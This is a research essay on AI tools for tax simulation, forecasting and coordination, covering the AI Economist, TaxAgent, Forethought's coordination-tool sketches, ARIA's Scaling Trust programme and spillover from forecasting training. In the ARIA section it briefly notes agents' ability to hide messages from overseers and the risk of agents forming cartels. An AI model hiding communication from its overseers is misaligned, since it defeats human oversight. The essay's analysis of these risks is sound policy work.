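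Another language model plays the planner and sets rates for seven income brackets. The model itself doesn't change, and the planner learns from information in its prompts. At the end of each tax year, the software adds the results to the next prompt, including the best schedule so far and its score, and the planner sets new rates. Each rate can move by at most 20 points at a time. Workers learn similarly, from notes recording, for example, that cutting their hours lowered their utility. They need time to adjust, and the planner reached 62% of the best achievable score with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with 128.

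The planner's score adds up every worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income, so that poorer workers count for more. This means the score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. Suppose a worker earning $40,000 has a utility of 8,000 and adds 0.2 to the score. If a new tax leads the worker to halve their hours, their income falls to $20,000 and their utility to 6,000, but they now add 0.3 to the score.

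On this measure, the planner's tax schedule did 93% better than US federal rates. The paper's abstract also reports an improvement over the Saez formula, but in the main experiment the schedule labelled "Saez" did better than the planner's, beating US rates by 114%. It also beat the planner's schedule in a simpler version with three brackets.

Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets, so they took the planner's final schedule, tried small changes to its rates and kept the best one. Because the search started from the planner's answer, it could hardly do worse than the planner. The result shows only that better schedules existed nearby, so it doesn't support the Saez formula. The researchers conclude that their planner came within 10–35% of the Saez optimum.

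The workers could also elect the planner. In one run with three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this danger to minorities in their voting experiments.

### TaxAgent and the schedule it beat

*TaxAgent* uses language models to simulate 50 households over 120 months in an economy with prices, wages, savings and interest rates. Each household reviews its past decisions every three months. The planner, also a language model, receives every household's income and wealth, along with figures for equality and productivity, and sets the tax rates.

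The planner's prompt asks it to adjust tax rates to build the society it considers best, without telling it exactly what to maximise. Wang and colleagues then score it on equality times productivity, with productivity measured as average wealth. For the first 40 months, TaxAgent did about as well as US rates and the Saez schedule. It then pulled ahead and mostly stayed ahead, including when the researchers used other language models as the planner.

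Wang and colleagues attribute the Saez schedule's weaker performance than TaxAgent's to its regressive rates, which were higher for poorer households. A simpler explanation may be that the simulation didn't use Saez's formula. In that formula, *G*(*z*) is the weight that society gives to people who earn more than *z*, which normally falls as income rises and so pushes tax rates up. The general formula in the appendix to *TaxAgent* instead uses *G*(*z*) for the share of people who earn less than *z*, which rises with income. Under that formula, rates start close to 100% for the poorest and fall towards zero for the richest.

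### What a win over simulated taxpayers means

Even with a correct formula, a win would show only that one tax schedule suits one set of simulated taxpayers better than another schedule does. The two simulations disagree about whether taxes raise or lower productivity. In the AI Economist, the learned taxes reduced productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. In TaxAgent, the untaxed economy had the lowest productivity, and its unemployment was above 10%, compared with 2–5% in the taxed economies. The papers measure productivity differently, but a government would want to know whether taxes make its country richer or poorer, and neither simulation can show which result is right.

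How strongly people respond to taxes matters most, and errors there can completely change the recommended rate. In the Saez formula with *G* at 0.25 and *α* at 2, a true elasticity of 0.5 gives a best rate of 43%. If simulated taxpayers exaggerate people's responses fivefold, as Park's simulated participants did in psychology experiments, the elasticity appears to be 2.5 and the best rate falls to 13%. Nobody has shown that simulated taxpayers exaggerate by this much, but neither tax study compares its simulated taxpayers' responses with those of real ones. LLM Economist matches the distribution of US incomes, which tests whether its population is realistic but not whether it responds to taxes as real people do.

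Better models don't necessarily simulate people more accurately. When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the simulation reached 98% of the maximum score instead of 90%, which they attributed to better optimisation. But people aren't perfect optimisers, and simulated people already behave too rationally in games played for money.

Researchers could test a simulated population on past reforms by giving it the old law, then the new one, and comparing the change in its working hours with the real change. Famous reforms would be poor tests because the model's training data will include their outcomes. Recent or obscure reforms would be better, but finding enough of them is difficult.

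### The missing record of alternatives

A protein's shape can be measured, so each entry in the Protein Data Bank is a complete answer. A country's economic statistics are incomplete because they record what happened after a tax rise but not what would have happened in the same years without it. A model trained on such records could learn which policies tend to go with which outcomes and mistake correlation for causation, like the minister in the earlier treaty example who thought that signing had halved the risk of war.

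Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues, in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, point out that social science has no public repository like the Protein Data Bank to establish the truth about many of its central concepts, partly because of privacy law and partly because researchers disagree about what to measure. Socioeconomic status, for example, may mean a person's income, their family's income, or a mix of income, wealth, education and occupation.

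Randomised trials are the best substitute, because the control group stands in for the missing alternative. These are the sizes of some existing collections:

| Collection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank, when DeepMind used it | about 170,000 structures |
| Development programmes, collected by Vivalt in 2020 | 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme |
| Economics field experiments, from Chen and colleagues | 276 experiments |
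| US survey experiments, from Ashokkumar and colleagues | 70 experiments, 469 effects |
| Trials with plans registered in advance, from Vivalt | 36 papers, 1,459 effects |

A single policy area may have far fewer studies. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* draws on 56 randomised US studies, in which offering someone a training place raised their chance of employment by two to three percentage points. The number of effects also overstates how much there is to learn from, because forty outcomes from one trial of one programme are closer to one case than to forty.

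Even several trials of the same programme can be a poor guide to the next. In Vivalt's 2020 collection, predicting each study from the others on the same programme and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations, larger than Astra's error on the newer trials. The samples differ, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that a programme's effect depends a lot on where and how people run it. A useful record would therefore need many cases of each kind of programme.

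Trials are also small compared with the policies they test. Training 500 people to be electricians may raise their wages, but training 500,000 could lower the wages of every electrician in the country. The AI Economist found a similar effect, in which a tax on one worker reduced the incomes of two others through trade. A trial that compares people in the same town can't detect such effects.

When some states adopt a law before others, researchers can estimate its effect by using the later states as a comparison. Suppose employment rises from 60% to 63% in a state that adopts a reform, and from 58% to 60% in one that doesn't. The estimated effect is one percentage point, the difference between the two increases, as long as both states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Two of the studies in Vivalt's 2026 sample use this method, one on school phone bans and one on limits to buying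 sugary drinks with food benefits. But each reform offers at most 51 cases in the US, counting Washington, D.C., and fewer in practice because neighbouring states influence each other.

Tax and census records might supply many more cases. Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, describes a project that matches people in training programmes with similar people who didn't take part, and reports that its estimates are as reliable as those from randomised trials. This could work for programmes that reach only some people, but not for a treaty, which applies to a whole country at once and may have no close precedent.

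Better record-keeping would enlarge the collection without any new trials. Vivalt's software extracted 14,103 questions from the plans for 39 papers, but could match only 5,307 to a reported result and put only 3,171 of those on a common scale. Economists could adopt a deposit rule like the one behind the Protein Data Bank, with one row for each planned outcome and its result.

### Looking for flaws before adoption

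Even if much of this is true, there is still a strong case for simulation, because finding a flaw in a policy is easier than predicting its average effect. In The AI Economist, the most skilled simulated worker learned to save tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Anyone could confirm with a few lines of arithmetic that this works, even if the worker was unrealistic.

Suppose a draft law pays a £3,000 benefit only to people who earn less than £20,000. A simulated worker on £19,900 turns down extra shifts worth £500, because taking them would leave the worker £2,500 worse off. An official who sees this can check it against the text of the law and replace the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. Simulating a hundred varied profiles might reveal a dozen such problems overnight, and if half are false alarms, officials will have wasted a few hours checking them.

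This use of simulation is older than modern AI. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, describe a 1960s program for simulating international crises. They also quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum on how writing a simulation exposes missing steps that a verbal theory can skip over, because the program won't run without them. Researchers also valued simulation because it let them try things they could never do to real people.

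Simulation is less useful when it finds no problems with a policy, because simulated people vary less than real ones. In Park's study, answers simulated from demographic profiles had only 70% of the spread of real answers, so a simulation may leave out the unusual people whose behaviour would make a policy fail. People who played the AI Economist's game online, for instance, obstructed one another in ways that the trained agents had not. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes from existing tests that replacing human subjects with simulated ones is unreliable. Simulation is better used to choose what to examine in a pilot with real people than to replace the pilot.

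Vivalt similarly argues that direct forecasts are useful if they beat the guesses officials would otherwise make, since officials often have to decide without a trial. She also found that the models' uncertainty estimates were roughly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time. A government could run its next trials on the policies with the widest ranges.

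### Simulated populations and the four tests

Researchers have plenty of data on what people tell pollsters but little on what they do when a rule changes. A few hundred trials are enough to test a general language model but probably too few to train a purpose-built model of how people respond to policy. Vivalt's results suggest that a general model can already be useful for programmes like those in the trials. For treaties and national tax reforms, there is almost no data to test a simulation against, and its confident answers rest on whatever the language model learned from its training text.

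When the task is to match real behaviour, the objective is simple, though the developer still has to choose the right measure. A model that exaggerates every effect can score well on correlation but will do worse on squared error. When the task is to choose the best policy, the objective depends on how welfare is defined, which was also disputed for the AI Economist. In TaxAgent, the language model decided what kind of society was best, a judgement that voters would expect to make for themselves.

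Progress would be easiest in independent testing. Economists already register trials months or years before publishing results, much as CASP's organisers received protein structures before they were public. An organiser could collect forecasts from simulated populations, single prompts and human experts when each trial starts, then score them when the results arrive, which has not been done for the tax planners.

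Researchers designing trials and officials drafting benefit rules could already use these simulations, because they can check the output before relying on it. A legislature would have more reason to be cautious. Even if a simulation predicted that the public would accept a tax, opponents could rightly object that simulated citizens can't consent to it.

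## Proposed and funded programmes for coordination tools

None of the working systems described so far came from a programme to deliver coordination tools before dangerous AI arrives. Salesforce and DeepMind were doing research, the CTBTO wanted better software for its analysts, and the forecasting companies serve customers. In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argued that people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should start building coordination tools deliberately. Several funders now pay for such work, though only some do so to reduce existential risk.

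### The case for building them early

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from the claim that some uses of AI would reduce the largest risks. Their examples are forecasting and other tools that help people understand what is happening, negotiation and inspection tools that help them cooperate, and systems aimed at one danger, such as software that stops people from synthesising a new pandemic virus.

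They expect companies to develop valuable applications soon after they become possible, even without help, and find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a major one forward by decades. But investors overlook some opportunities and take time to reach others. A determined funder might speed up the most profitable or fashionable applications by only a few weeks or months, but could speed up a tool by many months or even years if its customers can't pay much or few people have thought of it.

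Gains of this size matter more when AI is improving quickly, because a few months can separate two generations of models. A small shift can also change which of two capabilities arrives first. If a tool for designing pathogens were due in June and the matching defence in August, speeding up the defence by three months would make it available before the tool.

The last premise is that people can speed up a technology without anyone's permission. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts this with slowing a technology down, where other investors can replace any who withdraw and one breakthrough anywhere is enough to advance the technology. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still want some people to work on slowing dangerous AI, but they think that work is less promising and less neglected.

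This premise is much stronger for building a tool than for using one, because an arms inspector that only one side accepts can't verify anything. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect almost everyone to welcome faster progress on beneficial applications. That is doubtful for coordination tools, because a company that profits when its customers can't organise has good reason to resist a tool that helps them do so.

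They conclude that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on such applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications are very important. A person who helps to direct automated labour may influence far more work than they could do alone. Many people can also build tools at the same time, whereas people who go into politics compete for a few influential positions. The 30% figure is a judgement, not the result of a calculation, and it covers all the risk-reducing tools, including automated research on AI safety. Someone could accept every premise and still think 5% was enough, because the premises don't show how soon extra people would run out of useful projects.

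### Data, scaffolds, computing power and adoption

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to make an AI application available sooner. One is to supply training data and a way to score results. For example, a funder who wants AI to help people avoid serious mistakes could pay for a collection of known mistakes. A benchmark gives developers a training signal and a target to compete for. A prize for designing a better benchmark may sometimes achieve more than collecting data.

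Developers can also build scaffolds around existing models. A scaffold may be useful only until the next model arrives, but it can help produce data before then. If a thousand small firms used a crude negotiation assistant and agreed to share the records, later developers could learn from the firms' offers and outcomes.

AI systems often give better answers when they use more computing power. As AI takes over more research, what computing power is used for will increasingly determine which applications improve fastest. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want to persuade the company leaders and officials who will decide this. Few outsiders are in a position to persuade them, and a company that had promised computing power for treaty verification would be tempted to use it for something more profitable.

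Sometimes the AI is good enough but people don't use it because the interface is poor, they don't trust the supplier or their institution isn't ready. NET-VISA, for example, took a long time to be adopted, and more money for the algorithm would have done little to speed that up.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also advise planning for a time when AI labour is cheap. Suppose ten countries are negotiating a text with 20 disputed clauses, each of which they could include or leave out. There are about a million possible texts and 1,013 groups of two or more countries that might support one. Diplomats couldn't examine all the combinations, but an AI system could search many of them and estimate what each coalition would think of the text.

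### Competition from markets and newer models

One objection Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise to their own proposal is that market forces could swamp the effort. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and if a charity pays for a tool that a company was about to build, the company may build something else. Automation could also make today's expensive work cheap to repeat. They reply that a market might take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough for the effort to matter if people need the tool in that period. Funders can also choose tools that customers won't pay for, or work that is hard to automate because it depends on people. A successful demonstration may attract companies that had ignored the idea.

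The other objection is that new AI systems could make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer projects that would be useful soon, since the near future is easier to predict, and they favour good datasets over scaffolds made for one model.

Following both parts of that advice is hard. Datasets such as the Protein Data Bank last, but they take a long time to build. A scaffold is quick to build, but general models may soon catch up with it, as they tend to in forecasting. Tools that customers won't pay for may also lack committed users. The regular rounds of conditional forecasting questions suggested earlier might avoid most of these problems, because no single forecasting company has much reason to pay for them and they would stay useful as models changed.

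### Six tools that Forethought describes

A more concrete series followed in 2026. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces 19 possible tools that developers could build with AI in the near term. Another article in the series, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, covers six of them in detail, roughly in order from most to least achievable:

| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
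|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group privately, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until they can accept it | Members who lie or try to manipulate the system |
| Automated negotiation | Give each party an AI delegate and have a neutral program search for deals | Parties that gain by misstating what they want |
| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes over contracts cheaply, with reasons | Conflicting evidence and proof of neutrality |
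| Background networking | Introduce people whose aims or offers match | Protecting privacy without hiding collusion |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Access to records and the harm done by false accusations |
| Confidential monitoring | Check one party's secret records and tell the other only the conclusions | Very high reliability |

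Forethought treats DeepMind's system for drafting group statements as an early form of facilitation. It suggests that structured transparency might have prevented the UK Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Developers could test a structured transparency system on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron.

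Automated negotiation faces a limit that better AI cannot remove. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what a licence is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal can benefit both whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. But the buyer can get a better price by understating their value, and the seller by overstating theirs. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can secure every beneficial deal in a case like this unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Under the best procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's, which happens 28% of the time. The deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get about 84% of the possible gain.

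The proof assumes that both parties calculate perfectly. Forethought accepts that lying to a mediator will sometimes benefit a party, and hopes for a design where lying seldom helps or the parties can't easily tell when it would. An AI mediator could also help people who currently fall far short of the limit, especially when they have many issues to negotiate and little time.

Arbitration matters because people avoid agreements they can't afford to enforce. If two small firms in different countries want to sign a £3,000 contract and settling a dispute would cost £5,000, neither has much protection. In Forethought's sketch, a program would read the contract and ask both firms to confirm its interpretation before they signed. If a dispute arose, it would collect the records, work out how the law and each firm would view them, and explain its decision. Either firm could pay a small fee for another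 review or a larger one for a human reviewer. Forethought suggests a pilot in which the program decides real cases alongside human arbitrators, but only the human decisions take effect.

### Cartels, coups and extortion

The term "defense-favoured" in the sketches' title reflects a concern that speeding up coordination tools in general would be risky. The tools could also help people fix prices, run criminal networks or plan a coup. Two firms that have agreed to keep prices high can face the same payoffs as the two states in the earlier test-ban example, because each would like to undercut the other in secret. An AI auditor that read both firms' sales records and reported only whether either had cheated would hold their cartel together. It would also weaken one of the authorities' best methods against cartels, which is to offer leniency to the first member who confesses. That offer works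 because members don't trust each other.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had singled out commitment tools in 2025, because a tool that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose one state can do 10 points of damage to another while losing 3 itself, and demands 4 points to hold off. If the other refuses, the first state would lose 3 and gain nothing by attacking, so the threat isn't believable. But if the first state hands control to a program that nobody can switch off, and that will attack unless the demand is met, the other state must lose either 4 or 10. It gives up the 4 points, and the attack never happens.

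The threatened state could protect itself by making a binding commitment, before the other state acts, never to pay. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both do so at once, the attack goes ahead and both lose. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that binding commitments could lock in humanity's choices before people are wise enough to make them well.

The sketches still favour going ahead with carefully chosen versions. They argue that caution about AI may be close to impossible without better coordination, since competing developers have strong incentives to race. They also argue that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, perhaps with less thought about the risks, and that some versions carry little danger, such as facilitation that everyone can inspect, or widely available software that looks for loopholes in constitutions and voting rules.

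Another argument is that easier coordination might help large groups more than small ones, which already coordinate fairly well. Five conspirators form only ten pairs who need to trust each other, while a million citizens form about 500 billion. However, large-scale facilitation and negotiation could require a lot of computing power, and Forethought expects wealthy users to benefit first unless somebody intervenes. Relying on the same few language models would also mean that one hidden bias could affect thousands of negotiations.

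Forethought has not decided which versions are best and has found no convincing analysis by others. Funders therefore have to judge each project without a tested way to tell which are defensive.

### Grants and fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* describes a grant area for tools that help people with conflicting interests make decisions together, negotiate, resolve conflicts or design institutions. The tools must address serious problems, in areas such as climate change, armed conflict and large democratic systems. The Foundation wants applicants to define what counts as a good outcome and, where possible, compare their results with what people achieve without the tool.

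The AI must act directly on the conflict of interests, which excludes most proposals to summarise text, analyse images or data, or use chatbots. The Foundation doesn't expect to fund work on cooperation between individual people and AI systems. It also excludes work on social media, self-driving cars and market efficiency, unless the lessons would apply to more important problems. It is very unlikely to fund projects that companies would probably pay for. The Foundation receives many applications outside its scope.

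Excluding commercial projects directly addresses the worry that markets will dwarf the effort, but excluding general data analysis may go too far. A strict reader might reject NET-VISA because it only analyses seismic signals and does not address how states bargain, even though better detection can make a treaty easier to trust.

The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes no total budget for this area. It also offers PhD students scholarships of up to $40,000 a year, which are not limited to work on coordination tools. With the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on collective decision-making, it held a two-day workshop in Oxford for about 25 people. The Collective Intelligence Project's summary of the workshop, *AI For Institutions*, lists the AI Economist and DeepMind's redistribution rule trained on people's votes as tools that could help to design institutions. It also includes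 the question of where people could test such systems at lower stakes.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran the *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, which offered people stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, to plan and pilot projects of their own choosing on AI tools for coordination and better reasoning. Forethought's research on AI tools informed the call, according to Forethought's *Donate*. In its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, FLF says it thinks this work could be decisive in averting existential risk. Twelve weeks is enough to build a prototype and learn whether anybody wants it, but not to assemble a large dataset. Several projects have continued with FLF's support, but further fellowships are uncertain, according to a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter.

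Other funders have sought related work. fundsforNGOs' *Coefficient Giving* lists a call from the philanthropic funder of that name for AI that improves forecasting and reasoning, with planned grants of $100,000 to $1 million and a deadline of 30 January 2026. In *Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute asks for ways for AI systems to coordinate with one another and with people without giving all the power to one model, company or government.

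### The UK's Scaling Trust programme

The largest sum comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), the agency has set aside £49.8 million to help AI agents (programs that act on somebody's behalf) make secure agreements with agents they have no reason to trust.

ARIA's interest begins with the cost of making agreements. Nobody would draw up a contract over 2p worth of exhaust fumes, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or leaves it open. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the argument on which the programme rests, imagines that a delivery van's agent could instead pay a small fee to the agents of people who live there. Another example is a researcher who needs to check one fact in a patient's health record. The agents would work roughly like this:

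1. Each agent turns its user's wishes into exact rules, such as which fact the researcher may learn and what must stay hidden.
2. The agents negotiate a set of rules that both users can accept.
3. They choose or design a procedure that enforces the rules, using cryptography or secure chips.
4. Each agent reports the outcome to its user, with evidence that the agents followed the procedure.

In its first call, ARIA offered between £100,000 and £3 million per team for projects of 3 to 18 months. It planned to fund 3 research centres, 4 to 6 teams to build open-source tools, and 4 to 12 further research teams. The call now accepts applications continuously, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off.

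The programme also includes a contest called the Arena, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. ARIA plans to set aside £250,000 a quarter for individual challenge prizes and £1 million for each season's grand prize. Innovate UK Business Connect separately lists a contract of up to £10 million to design and build the Arena. It will be a physical site in the UK where agents run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses. ARIA had planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, according to its *Scaling Trust* web page.

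ARIA shares some of Forethought's worries. It warns that teaching agents cryptography could help badly behaved agents or malicious people form cartels against everyone else. It also lists hiding messages from overseers among the special abilities of AI agents that could make new kinds of cooperation possible, though this ability would also help a cartel.

ARIA's second interest is closer to public policy. *Collective Flourishing* (Wheeler, 2025) proposed tools that would help societies understand complicated problems and agree on shared plans. ARIA paused work on a programme while Wheeler, its director, was on extended leave. In August 2026 it merged the area into the one containing Scaling Trust.

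### How close any of this comes to AlphaFold

The Arena most resembles CASP, the contest that tracked progress on predicting protein structures. Both have regular rounds and open entry, and ARIA has no product of its own to promote. Scoring will be harder than in CASP, where assessors could compare each prediction with a measured structure. ARIA will score agents on both how well they complete tasks and how well they obey their users' security rules.

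Suppose one agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 and leaks data 5 times, while another completes 70 and leaks once. The first is better only if a leak does less harm than five failed tasks. Somebody has to judge how much harm a leak does relative to a failed task, and the answer will differ between a shopping agent and one that handles medical records. ARIA plans to pay quarterly prizes "until we get to a good metric", so it treats the question as open.

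Security scores also depend on how good the attackers are. An agent that no red team has broken may be secure, or may have faced only weak attackers. Paying red teams should help, and a contest to detect hidden AI training would need a similar arrangement. But a rising score could still mean either that the agents improved or that the best attackers went elsewhere, a problem CASP's organisers never had.

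In other ways Scaling Trust is unlike AlphaFold. DeepMind pursued a single task, while ARIA wants tools that work across many fields. DeepMind could use the Protein Data Bank, which would cost hundreds of times the programme's budget to reproduce, but ARIA's grants may pay for some datasets, such as collections of security protocols. The Arena will also test trading and payments, so good results would be weak evidence that governments would let agents negotiate for them.

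The grant schemes and fellowships resemble AlphaFold even less, since each supports varied projects and none is organised around a shared dataset or score. The Institute for Progress's plan for repeating AlphaFold's success comes closer, but it concerns natural science.

Of Forethought's six tools, arbitration may be the best candidate for such an effort. Arbitrators have decided many contract disputes, although most of the records are confidential. An organiser could get permission to use some of them, give entrants the evidence but not the decisions, and count how often each program reached the same decision as the arbitrators. To set a realistic target, two arbitrators could decide the same cases separately, and a program would then need to agree with each of them as often as they agreed with each other. A program that met this target could still copy any bias the arbitrators shared, so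 agreement would not prove fairness. Firms already pay to settle disputes, so the tool would have users, but companies would also have a reason to build it without a charity's help.

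## Whether coordination tools can advance without general capability

A program that settles contract disputes would have to read contracts, emails and legal arguments, so its developers would almost certainly build it on a general language model. This raises two problems for a funder who wants protective tools to arrive before dangerous AI. The tool may have to wait for better general models (dependence), and work on the tool may speed up the progress of general AI (spillover). A tool can have one problem without the other. Software built around an existing chatbot depends entirely on that chatbot, but its developers may learn nothing from building it that would advance general AI. A dataset collected for a narrow tool can later help train a general model, even if the tool never needed one.

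### Dependence and spillover in each case

| Tool | Type | Dependence on general AI | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Purpose-built | Low | Very low |
| AI Economist, RegretNet, DeepMind's redistribution rules | Purpose-built | Low | Very low |
| NET-VISA | Purpose-built | None | None to speak of |
| Forecasters trained on past outcomes | Fine-tuned | High | Uncertain |
| DeepMind's group statements, Centaur | Fine-tuned | High | Uncertain |
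| Cassi's forecaster, simulated taxpayers | Scaffold | Very high | Low |
| AI auditor for secret records | Scaffold on a sealed machine | Very high | Moderate |
| ARIA's contracting agents | Scaffold or fine-tuned | Very high | Moderate to high |
| Random checks of training records, chips that need signatures | No trained model | None | None |

Purpose-built tools depend least on general AI and contribute least to it. NET-VISA, a statistical model of seismic waves and monitoring stations, would be no use to a chatbot company. The networks that learned to copy players in DeepMind's investment game trained in hours on ordinary processors. Even AlphaFold used only about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, according to *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. AlphaFold borrowed its attention mechanism from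 research on machine translation, so it benefited from general AI, but it didn't depend on better chatbots.

A fine-tuned forecasting model gets most of its skill from its base model. Afifi and colleagues started with one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. When a better base model appears, someone has to repeat the training, often with new questions.

Scaffolds depend on general AI more than the other tools do, because the general model supplies nearly all of their capability. The AI auditor is an extreme case. Its sealed machine could be ready long before any language model is reliable enough to support an accusation that a nuclear power is cheating, and a programme that paid to make models that reliable would be paying for general AI progress.

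### Data and tests that others can reuse

The Institute for Progress, which wants faster science, counts it as a benefit that general models could also use a specialist dataset for training, fine-tuning or analysis. A funder who doesn't want to speed up general AI would have to count the same reuse as a drawback.

The effect on general capability depends on the data. Earthquake bulletins and votes on how to split a fund would add almost nothing to a general model. Forecasting questions might add more, because developers who use reinforcement learning on general models need large numbers of tasks whose answers a program can check.

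Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated such tasks automatically. One language model read about 248,000 news articles and wrote three questions about each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Another model threw out unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 questions for about $2,200, or roughly four cents each. The questions become outdated, but the researchers published their code, and anyone can run the same procedure on newer articles.

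Tests can also spill over to general models, because general developers can optimise for the benchmarks Forethought recommends as easily as specialists can. Better tests of conditional forecasting would probably make general models better at it. The funder wants that ability, so this spillover matters little unless it extends to other skills.

ARIA's Arena is harder to defend on these grounds. A general agent also needs the skills it will reward, such as trading and keeping a user's secrets. Companies have reason to be wary of agents that leak secrets, so making agents safe to deal with also makes them easier to sell. ARIA might reply that agents are coming anyway and that secure ones are better than insecure ones. This is a reasonable argument for running the programme despite the spillover, but not a reason to think there will be none.

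Keeping data private would limit reuse and remove much of what made the Protein Data Bank valuable. Rival governments would also have less reason to trust a forecaster if they couldn't examine its training questions.

### What forecasting practice does to other skills

The same study provides the most direct evidence on fine-tuning. Chandak and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to give an answer and a probability for each question. After training, its calibration improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects).

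Better calibration can make a model more useful without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. With better calibration, it could identify 50 of its answers as very doubtful, only three of them right, and withhold them. It would then get 37 of the other 50 right, or 74%. A company selling a general assistant would value that improvement, so it counts as spillover.

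In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a different kind of calibration, the ability to produce random outputs in the right proportions. They fine-tuned 12 models on easily generated synthetic examples from mathematical distributions, and the models also improved at making random choices described in ordinary language.

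Chandak and colleagues claim a general gain only in calibration. They say a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for information efficiently and revise its beliefs correctly, which they call long-standing challenges in the quest for general intelligence. They think forecasting training on a larger scale might bring progress on these challenges. A funder who wants a narrow tool should know that some of the people able to build it would welcome gains in general capability.

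Reinforcement learning on other subjects gives their hope some support. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), the starting model solved 58.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Training on mathematics raised this by 24.4 points, training on questions from the web by 25.7, and training on chat by 23.8, although the mathematics and web sets contained little programming. The three gains are similar, so the subject probably mattered less than the training procedure. The models also made fewer reasoning errors on mathematics problems, so they had learned more than how to format an answer.

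*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model only on logic puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This measure is generous, because a problem that the model solves only 2% of the time has a 48% chance of counting as solved, but the rise does show that some ability carried over from puzzles to mathematics.

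Training in one domain does not always improve performance in others. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training on code alone gave the best coding scores but lowered performance in mathematics and science, while training on mathematics generalised much better. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of such transfer as still debated. Training on forecasting could generalise well, like mathematics, or poorly, like code.

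Even if forecasting resembles mathematics, practising it may have little effect on the most advanced AI. Chandak and colleagues saw their largest gain, 25 percentage points of accuracy, in a Llama model that had never had reinforcement learning. Frontier models have already had a lot of it, so forecasting practice would probably teach them less. The study was also very small by industry standards. The final training run used about 1,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) on a machine with eight H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, and all the experiments together used about 20,000. The 2,000 H100s that Nvidia made available for training Evo 2, the DNA model, could have done that much computing in ten hours.

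Large developers would gain more from the methods than from the trained model. One useful lesson is how to train a model to guess when its confidence is low. Chandak and colleagues scored a correct answer given with probability *q* as 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one as −*q*². If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it reports that probability, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.01. That is barely above the 0 it gets for expressing no confidence in any answer, and a model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When the researchers added one point for every correct answer, the expected score for the same guess rose to 0.11 and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

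This would help with any task where a model must guess, so other developers could copy it. But so far, forecasting researchers have adopted more methods from other areas than they have contributed. Chandak and colleagues took their training algorithm from work on mathematical reasoning, and their probability score matches one that another group had already used for questions in other fields.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether training a model on forecasting also improves its other capabilities. They could take three copies of a strong open model, train one on forecasting and another on mathematics with the same amount of computing power, leave the third unchanged, and compare all three on tests of programming, planning and persuasion. A funder could pay for this test before funding a large forecasting programme.

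### Money, attention and talent

Forethought thinks some tools, such as those for automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress. In its view, they could change the pace of that progress only by adding to the general excitement about AI and bringing in investment, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. It expects the net effect to be very small.

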